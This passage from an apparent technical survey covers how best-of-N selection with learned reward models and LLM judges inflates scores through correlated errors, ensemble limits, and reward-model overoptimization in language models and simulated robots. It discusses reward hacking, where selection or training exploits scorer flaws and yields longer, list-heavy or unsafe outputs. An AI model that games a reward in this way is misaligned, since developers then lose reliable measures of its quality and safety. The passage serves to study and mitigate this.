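Confidence intervals for the winner's true value can't be as narrow as those for differences between candidates, because they have to allow for the shared error. Zrnic and Fithian note that using the exact joint distribution of the errors can improve considerably on a Bonferroni correction when the errors are highly correlated. For sixteen candidates with a correlation of 0.8, 95% joint confidence requires about 2.6 standard errors on either side, compared with 2.96 under Bonferroni. The width can't fall below 1.96 standard errors on either side, the figure for a single score.

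### Errors shared by some of the candidates

A reward model that overrates long answers adds a shared error to the scores of long answers but not short ones. This error cancels when the model compares two long answers but not when it compares a long answer with a short one. Selection then favours the group with the largest shared error.

Suppose a language model writes equal numbers of answers in four styles, all equally good on average. The reward model scores long answers 1.2 too high, bulleted lists 0.4 too high, plain paragraphs 0.4 too low and very short answers 1.2 too low. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The errors shared within each style have a variance of 0.8 and the errors specific to each answer have a variance of 0.2, so the total error variance is again 1.

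| Candidates | Chance that a long answer wins | Winner's true value | Overstatement from the group error | Overstatement from the idiosyncratic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 73% | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 82% | 1.82 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 87% | 2.27 | 1.09 | 0.45 |

With sixteen candidates, the winner is worth 1.30, which is close to the 1.25 for fully independent errors and well below the 1.61 for an error shared by all. Drawing more answers doesn't average out the group error, because every additional long answer is also scored 1.2 too high. With more candidates, the group error's contribution to the overstatement approaches the full 1.2.

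The winner's true value keeps rising only because the four styles are equally good. If long answers were worth 0.5 less on average than the others, they would still get the highest average score, and adding candidates would make the worst style more likely to win.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested an extreme case on school mathematics problems. A random answer was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing from 32 answers, a perfect verifier reached 77.2%, but one that rewarded only the right format reached 21.3%. The format verifier scored all well-formatted answers the same, so extra candidates didn't help it find a right one. A verifier with a random 10% of its verdicts reversed still reached 53.1%.

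Other groups of answers with shared errors are harder to spot than long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looks for errors tied to the writing style of particular language models by correlating reward models' scores with each answer's probability under different language models.

An analyst who knows the groups but not their errors can treat those errors as random when shrinking the scores. Suppose there are four answers in each style, and the styles' errors are independent with mean 0 and variance 0.8. Differences within a style keep the weight of 0.83, but a style's average score gets a weight of only 1/(1.2 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.23.

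| Answer | Score | Average score of its style | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best long answer | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| Best short answer | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.62 |

The short answer is the better choice despite its lower score, because it stands out more from others in the same style.

Measuring the group errors is better still. If people accurately judge 25 answers in each style, the average difference between score and verdict estimates that style's error, with a standard error of about 0.09. The analyst can then subtract this estimate from the score of every answer in that style.

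### Where the correlations come from in a linear reward head

Reward models often end in a linear head. The rest of the network turns answer i into a list of numbers, its features x(i), and the score is a weighted sum of these features. If training sets the weight on a feature too high, the model overrates every answer that has a lot of that feature. Let Ω be the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights. The covariance between the errors of answers i and j is

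x(i)ᵀ Ω x(j),

and the variance of the error in their difference is

(x(i) − x(j))ᵀ Ω (x(i) − x(j)).

Suppose each answer has two features, length and clarity, each either 1 or −1. The errors in the two weights are independent, with a variance of 0.8 for length and 0.2 for clarity, so every answer's score has an error variance of 1. The table compares a long, clear answer with two others.

| Compared with | Error correlation | Standard error of the difference |
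|---|---|---|
| Long, unclear answer | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Short, clear answer | −0.6 | 1.79 |

The two long answers share the error in the weight on length. When a long answer competes with a short one, that error raises one score and lowers the other, so the noise in the difference between their scores exceeds the 1.41 for independent errors.

For a model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule, Ω is approximately the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

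H = Σ p(1 − p) · z zᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z is the difference between the two answers' features, and p is the probability that people prefer the first. If few comparisons pit long answers against short ones, H contains little information about length and the weight on length stays uncertain. A comparison with even odds contributes about five times as much as one with 95% odds and the same feature difference.

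In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use this matrix to choose which pairs people should compare next. The width of the confidence interval for the difference between two answers is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z). They argue that the interval's position matters as well as its width. If a wide interval lies entirely above zero, it is already clear which answer is better, so another label is more useful for a pair whose interval includes zero.

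The matrix also lets an analyst resample with little compute. Instead of retraining the model for each resample, the analyst can draw two hundred sets of weights from a normal distribution with covariance Ω and score all the candidates with each set. The scores are automatically paired because each draw applies the same weights to every candidate.

The approximation treats the features as fixed and assumes that some set of weights gives the true values. It therefore misses errors in the features. Like retraining on resampled data, it also misses any bias shared by all the comparisons.

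### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often check a scorer by correlating its scores with trusted labels over many prompts and answers. The correlation combines agreement about which prompts have good answers with agreement about which answer to a given prompt is best, and only the second matters for best-of-N.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with the quality labels included in a dataset of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four answers from Llama language models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Choosing the highest-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that choosing by label would have given (95% interval 19% to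 23%, from resampling whole prompts).

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is the sum of a part from between prompts and a part from within them. The within-prompt part is

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06,

so only 0.06 of the 0.47 reflects any ability to choose between answers to the same prompt.

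The overall correlation can also be too low. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.8, true values don't vary systematically between prompts, but the shared error does. The correlation between scores and true values over many prompts is then 0.71, but it would be 0.91 with the shared error removed.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) proves that in the normal model, the fraction of a perfect scorer's gain that a scorer achieves equals its correlation with true value. When choosing among candidates for the same prompt, the relevant correlation is the one within that prompt. Landesberg's tests of five judges on the same 500 prompts fit this well.

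| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, the share of the gain is within 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, while the overall correlation overestimates it by 11 to 23 points. The rule can fail when errors aren't normally distributed. In a synthetic test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the possible gain with 4,096 candidates.

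The audit's results also depend on which answers it includes. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four answers. Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but did not change which answers they chose.

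GPT-5 did poorly partly because it used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Asking it which of two answers was better raised its share of the gain from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs, though these included 500 easy ones. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg's labels are only estimates of quality, which probably makes the judge look worse than it is. Choosing by noisy labels produces its own winner's curse, which inflates the estimated gain from a perfect choice. If half of the labels' variance within prompts were independent noise, the judge would capture about 30% of the available gain rather than 21%.

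## Errors shared between the models of an ensemble

Developers can score each answer with several reward models and choose the one with the highest average score. If one model overrates an answer by chance, the others probably won't, so the average should be less noisy and the winner's score less inflated. But models often make the same mistake about the same answer. Averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake, which can decide which answer wins unless it shifts every candidate's score equally.

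### The variance of the average error

Suppose J models score an answer, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Independent models would bring this down to σ²/J. For five models with ρ = 0.6, it is σ²(0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68σ². Since 1/0.68 is about 1.5, the five models reduce noise only as much as 1.5 independent ones. By the formula given earlier for correlated verifier errors, the effective number of models is

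J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67 in this example.

The table applies this to the normal model with sixteen candidates and s = σ = 1. Errors on different candidates are independent.

| Models | Overstatement, independent models | Effective number at ρ = 0.6 | Overstatement at ρ = 0.6 | Winner's true value at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
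| 5 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 1.40 |

Five independent models would remove about three quarters of the overestimation, while five correlated ones remove about a quarter. Increasing the number of correlated models from five to twenty removes little more.

### What disagreement measures

An obvious way to check an ensemble is to see whether its models agree. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. If all the models use the same scale and any offset for a prompt is common to them, its expected value is

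σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For the five models, this is 0.32σ². Adding the 0.68σ² above gives σ², because disagreement is exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. If ρ rises to 0.9 while σ stays the same, disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the variance of the average error rises to 0.92σ², so a developer who tracked only disagreement would think the ensemble had improved when it had become less accurate.

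No statistic computed from the models' scores alone can reveal an error they all share. As with reward models retrained on new data, a shared preference for long answers may reflect real quality or a common error, and the scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that the scores don't change if any function of the answer is added to its true value and subtracted from every model's error. To find a shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or assumptions about how the errors arise.

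Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement tracks error. They trained one model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the random starting weights of their last layer and in which comparisons they learned from.

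The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement about a pair of summaries and its error on that pair was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained 13% of the variance in error. In a separate test with human labels, training on the pairs the ensemble disagreed about most worked no better than training on random pairs. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

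Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, where scores with low uncertainty were far more reliable. Each of their models predicts a distribution of scores, and an ensemble of these models also shows how much they disagree. Low disagreement can make an accurate score more likely and still not rule out errors that all the models share. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and initialization had the largest effect on performance.

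### How far a search can exploit the average

Afrin and Shihab also derive limits on the harm when a developer chooses among N candidates by the ensemble's average score. Let v be the variance of the average error, and suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. Leaving aside any offset common to all candidates,

average overstatement ≤ √(2v · ln N),

average regret ≤ 2√(2v · ln N).

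The second limit follows from the first. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, so the regret can't exceed the winner's error minus the best candidate's error. That difference is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates.

With v = 0.68 and sixteen candidates, the limits are 1.94 for overstatement and 3.88 for regret. These limits are loose, since the actual averages in the normal model are 0.93 and 0.40. The limits grow by a factor of only 1.41 when the number of candidates rises from 16 to 256. With ρ = 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would only reduce them to 77% of their value for a single model.

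The limits don't require candidates' errors to be independent. They hold even if the generator adapts its next answer to earlier scores, as long as the next error, given everything that came before, still averages zero and has light tails. Training a language model against the ensemble can break this condition, because it moves the language model toward answers that all the reward models overrate.

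Afrin and Shihab checked the limits in 120 simulated settings with normally distributed errors, up to eight models and up to 32 candidates. Average overstatement was at most 56% of its limit, and average regret was at most 12% of its limit. The simulations satisfied every assumption by design, so they test the algebra, not whether real reward models behave this way.

### Two outside measures of quality

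Measuring v requires the true values, which developers rarely have, so they often substitute the scores of a stronger judge outside the ensemble. The judge also makes errors, and these look exactly like errors shared by all the models. For example, if the judge underrates an answer by 1, every model appears to overrate it by 1. If the judge's noise has variance τ² and is independent of the models' errors, the estimate of v is too high by τ², while the disagreement between the models doesn't change.

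Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures. Let ē be the ensemble's average error and η₁ and η₂ the errors of the two measures. Subtracting each measure from the ensemble's average score gives two estimates of the error, ē − η₁ and ē − η₂, apart from any constant offset. If ē, η₁ and η₂ are all independent of one another, the covariance of the two estimates is

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē) = v,

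because the noise in one measure has nothing to do with the noise in the other.

They tested this on 200,000 simulated errors of a four-model ensemble with ρ = 0.5, for which v is 0.625.

| Noise variance of each measure | Estimate of v from one measure | Estimate of v from two measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.50 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1.00 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

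Independent errors are hard to get with real models. If the ensemble and both measures overrate long answers by the same amount, that error cancels out of both differences, and the method estimates it as zero. An exact check of a mathematical answer and a separate judge are more credible as independent measures than two closely related language models.

On real data, Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-measure method into a formal guarantee for bounded scores and tried it on the mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was no tighter than the range of the scores, and they estimate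 that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. So far, the method has only been shown to work in simulation.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Its scores counted as true value, and its preferences served as training labels for much smaller reward models. They trained five small models on the same data from the same pretrained model, changing only the random seed, and selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. They combined the five scores in three ways:

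- the mean;
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five;
- an uncertainty-penalized score, which is the mean minus 0.5 times the variance of the five scores.

With clean labels, all three improved the final true value by up to about 30% over the average single model. Coste and colleagues then flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree, and the improvement rose to as much as 75%. With these noisy labels, the true value of answers chosen by the mean eventually fell as candidates were added, but the true value of answers chosen by the worst-case or penalized score did not.

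Neither of these cautious rules removes an error that all the models share. In the normal model with ρ = 0.6, taking the lowest of five scores subtracts 0.74σ on average from every answer's score. This reduces the overestimation, but the choice is slightly worse than with the mean, because the lowest score has an error variance of 0.78σ² and the mean has 0.68σ². Cautious rules can improve the choice when the models disagree more about some answers than others, for instance because one model badly overrates an answer.

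In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes reward models too similar. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, again varying the seed, to get 25 reward models per size for each task. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate.

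The differences appeared after selection. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored those summaries 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. (A random summary scored 0.67.) The measured overstatement is therefore 0.25 using models from the same run, less than half of the 0.53 measured using models from other runs. Even 0.53 probably underestimates the overstatement, because all the models were trained on the same human comparisons.

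Ensembles of five models showed the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model rated the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the generator.

| Scorer | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

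Here, using the mean of the ensemble's scores worked slightly better than using the lowest score or the mean minus one standard deviation. The larger reward model used for evaluation had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did significantly better than those with shared pretraining on summaries, but not on assistant replies.

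Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the ensembles and found failures that every member shared. With a reward for helpfulness, roughly 50% of replies were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original text. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. They suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training can move the outputs far from the data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

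Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the decline under best-of-N, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors without eliminating it. The designs of the experiments explain part of this difference. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's score as the true value, so if that model scored long answers higher, small models that learned to do the same weren't making an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and examined the outputs directly, which revealed the shared failures.

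Afrin and Shihab ran a newer test with five reward models from three families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. On 120 test problems, the five models' mean score picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the selected answers' scores were less inflated. The mean still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one among the 32 answers. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the models by their error covariances made no detectable difference to the choice.

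### How correlated language-model judges are

Since 2026, several teams have measured how often language-model judges make the same errors. An error is a verdict, such as which of two answers is better, that differs from a trusted label. The formula for the effective number of judges is the same as for reward models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%.

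All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If judges of this accuracy had voted independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli included many items on which people disagree, and if the human majority chose a debatable label, all nine judges can appear wrong together. A noisy outside measure causes the same distortion. But label noise alone probably doesn't explain correlations of this size. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly flipped up to 10% of their reference labels, and the average correlation between their judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

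Several panels have been compared on pairs of answers where the better answer was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that labels products for online shops, with 21 combinations of models and prompts.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
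| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open models was much lower, at 0.07. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, errors were more correlated within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34).

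A panel with a higher effective number of judges is not always more accurate. The three frontier judges in the table were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right 91.5% of the time, because its weaker members made more errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage, and the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%).

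### When all the models like the winner

Agreement within an ensemble does not show that the winner's score is accurate. When the five models with ρ = 0.6 from the earlier example are used to choose among sixteen answers, their scores for the winner typically have a standard deviation of 0.63. A developer who treats the models as independent would divide this by √5 and estimate the standard error of their average score as 0.28. But that average is too high by 0.93 in expectation, and 0.82 of this comes from errors that all five models share. The developer cannot detect the overestimate from the spread of the scores, because in the normal model that spread is no larger for the winner than for any other answer.

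The same mistake makes shrinkage too weak. The winner's average score is 2.29, and shrinking it with the correct error variance of 0.68 gives the right forecast of its true value, 1.36. Using the variance estimated from the models' disagreement, 0.28² = 0.08, gives 2.12, which removes less than a fifth of the overstatement.

As with errors shared within a style of answer, a developer can measure the overstatement by comparing scores with people's verdicts. With accurate verdicts on the winners from 100 prompts, the developer could estimate the 0.93 overstatement with a standard error of about 0.07. The raters whose comparisons trained the models are a poor choice to give these verdicts, because they may share the models' errors.

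## Picking the best of N responses or actions with a learned scorer

The most direct check on a reward model is to have people judge the answers it selects, but an experiment that varies the number of candidates, the reward model and its training data would need far too many judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore treats the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true values and uses smaller reward models to pick the answers. Coste and colleagues later applied the same design to ensembles.

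### How gold scores rise and fall

Gao and colleagues trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers, and a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters determined which answer in each pair was better. They then used each reward model to pick the best of N answers and scored the pick with the gold model. As N grew, the reward model's score for its pick kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

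A simple formula fits the gold scores:

R = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

R is the average gold score of the chosen answers minus that of a random answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen answers and the generator's ordinary output. It is zero for a single candidate and grows slowly, to 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d when selection is mild, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as d increases.

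R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. KL grows with the logarithm of N, so the decline takes a very large number of candidates. If the peak is at N = 100, the chosen answers keep 56% of their maximum gain at N = 60,000 and lose all of it only at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its prediction up to N = 60,000 and found that it held.

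Selecting with larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one's, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same.

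If errors are independent and normally distributed, they inflate the winner's score but never make its true value fall as candidates are added. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides random noise affected the results. The curves don't show flaws that the small models share with the gold model, and neither do the tests by Coste and colleagues.

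Later work mostly calls the decline "reward hacking". A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents best-of-N as an alternative to training a language model against the reward model, but warns that the method can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same decline in simulated robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier simulated each sequence five steps ahead and averaged two scores, one for progress on the task and one that penalized safety violations, such as touching a person's hand. The robot carried out the sequence with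 the highest average, and the process repeated.

The verifier was itself a simulator, so the researchers could add known errors to it without changing the robot's actual surroundings. One flawed verifier had errors in object positions, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The test covered 60 task cases with ten runs each. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without a violation.

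| Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, wrong object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Best of 75, average of the three flawed verifiers | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

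On average, selecting with a flawed verifier was better than not selecting. It produced about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

On some tasks, adding candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks involving people, with the verifier whose arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, wrong object positions cut safe completions from five runs in ten with 5 candidates to one in ten with 75.

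Khattar and colleagues say they chose these examples after seeing the results. That choice is also subject to the winner's curse, because a group picked for its large measured decline was probably also unlucky at 75 candidates. When they increased the runs per case from 10 to 18, safe completion in the tasks involving people still fell, from 77% to 64%. This is somewhat reassuring, although the larger sample includes the original runs.

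In that group the verifier's scores for the chosen movements also fell as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, so it isn't a clear case of scores rising while choices get worse. The easiest obstacle tasks with wrong object positions are a clearer example. Over the same range, the verifier's average score for the chosen movements rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completions fell from 16 in 50 runs to 10.

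### Unsafe movements that look safe

A robot may choose an unsafe movement because the verifier misses the violation. The verifier may also predict the violation but score the movement so highly for progress that the robot still chooses it. Khattar and colleagues counted the missed violations in 40 of the 60 cases. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

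Suppose that 1% of candidate movements would hit an obstacle, but the verifier misclassifies them as safe and they score higher than any safe movement, perhaps because they take the shortest path. The chance of drawing at least one such movement is 5% with 5 candidates and 53% with 75, even though the verifier's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

Unsafe choices increased with more candidates even under a stricter safety rule. For the verifier with wrong object positions, Khattar and colleagues discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the most progress among the rest. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with the first 5 saved candidates to 161 with all 75. Part of this rise may be due to the count excluding decisions in which no candidate looked safe. There were 268 such decisions with 5 candidates and none with 75. These decisions probably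 involved dangerous situations, so they could account for many of the 66 additional unsafe choices.

Even so, total violations over all 60 cases fell slightly with more candidates, presumably because the robot chose fewer movements that the verifier correctly predicted to be unsafe. The remaining violations are harder to prevent because no rule that uses only the verifier's predictions can distinguish a missed violation from a safe movement.

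### Sampling by exponentiated score

Soft best-of-N avoids relying entirely on the top score:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give candidate i the weight exp(λ · S(i)).
3. Choose one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The parameter λ sets how strongly the rule favors high-scoring candidates. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the four answers about the moon, which scored 2.1, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the rule chooses the top answer 53% of the time with λ = 1 and 96% of the time with λ = 4.

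The rule itself assumes nothing about the errors, but whether it helps depends on them. A small increase in λ changes each candidate's probability p(i) at the rate

p(i) · (S(i) − average score),

where the average is weighted by the current probabilities. The expected true value therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the candidates, weighted in the same way. Sharper selection is better as long as this covariance is positive on average. In the normal model it always is, so ordinary best-of-N is the best choice. Softer selection can only help if higher scores go with lower true values somewhere among the candidates likely to be chosen.

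Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection with 75 candidates and four values of λ. With the best λ for each verifier, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were wrong. Violations fell in all three cases. The softest setting lost most of the gain from selection.

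These gains are probably too high, because the best of four settings was chosen using the same runs that measured its gain. With 600 runs per setting, an increase of 4.3 points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Two of the results are also better than the 49.8% that best-of-N achieved with a perfect verifier. This could be due to chance, but another possible reason is that even the perfect verifier looks only five steps ahead, so the movement it scores highest isn't always the best one for the whole task.

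### Tuning the number of candidates

If the true value rises and then falls as candidates are added, a developer can try to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, a procedure for finding that peak. It requires a one-time sample of answers with both reward-model scores and trusted quality labels. The labels could come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use.

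HedgeTune converts each score to its quantile u among all the answers. With Q(u) again the average true value of answers at quantile u, it then looks for the N that satisfies

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + N ln u is positive only above the quantile e^(−1/N), which is 0.94 for N = 16 and 0.99 for N = 100. The positive and negative weights cancel, so the integral compares the answers above that quantile with those below it. Going beyond 100 candidates helps only if the weighted average of true quality is higher in the top 1% of answers than in the rest. Only ten of 1,000 labelled answers are in that top 1%, so reliably tuning a large N takes many labels.

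The same idea works for soft best-of-N, where the best λ makes the average covariance between score and true value zero. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson variable and keeps the highest-scored candidate. Its single parameter varies continuously. If the scores are evenly spread, the result is almost identical to the theoretically best trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence.

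They call their main theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking". It claims that for any true value within fixed limits, the expected true value either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. That is too strong. Suppose the true value at quantile u is

3.61u − 6.41u² + 3.33u³,

which stays between 0 and 0.64. The winner is then worth 0.50 on average with one candidate, 0.53 with two, 0.50 with ten and 0.52 with a hundred, so the curve turns twice. The proof relies on Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, which limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that changes with N.

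Their conclusion does hold if Q has a single peak. Q doesn't change with N, so Karlin's theorem applies to it and implies that the curve against N can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a peak and then falls all the way to the highest scores, the curve must eventually fall as N grows. Not every imperfect scorer causes this decline, since Q never falls with independent normal errors.

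Khalaf and colleagues first tested the procedure on an artificial reward model that was accurate except on the top few percent of answers, which it ranked in reverse. When this affected 5% of answers, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true value than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates. They then repeated the gold-model design with small reward models trained on comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the comparisons were mislabeled. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-N curve and stayed there as N grew. For some reward models whose scores were inversely related to true value throughout, the best λ was zero, which means picking an answer at random.

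Tuning can fail when the labelled examples don't resemble later choices. Khattar and colleagues also adjusted the relative weights of safety and progress in their robot verifiers to maximize the score in the accurate simulator. Combined with soft selection, the new weights raised safe completion to 86% in the tasks involving people where best-of-N had declined to 70%. But for the arm that responded too weakly, weights fitted on three tasks lowered safe completion on the other 57 from 54.2% to 48.8%. For wrong object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

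### Capping how much selection can favour an answer

In best-of-N, drawing more candidates raises the chance of finding a good answer, but it also makes the choice depend more on the reward model's highest scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can hurt performance and gives a method that controls the two effects separately.

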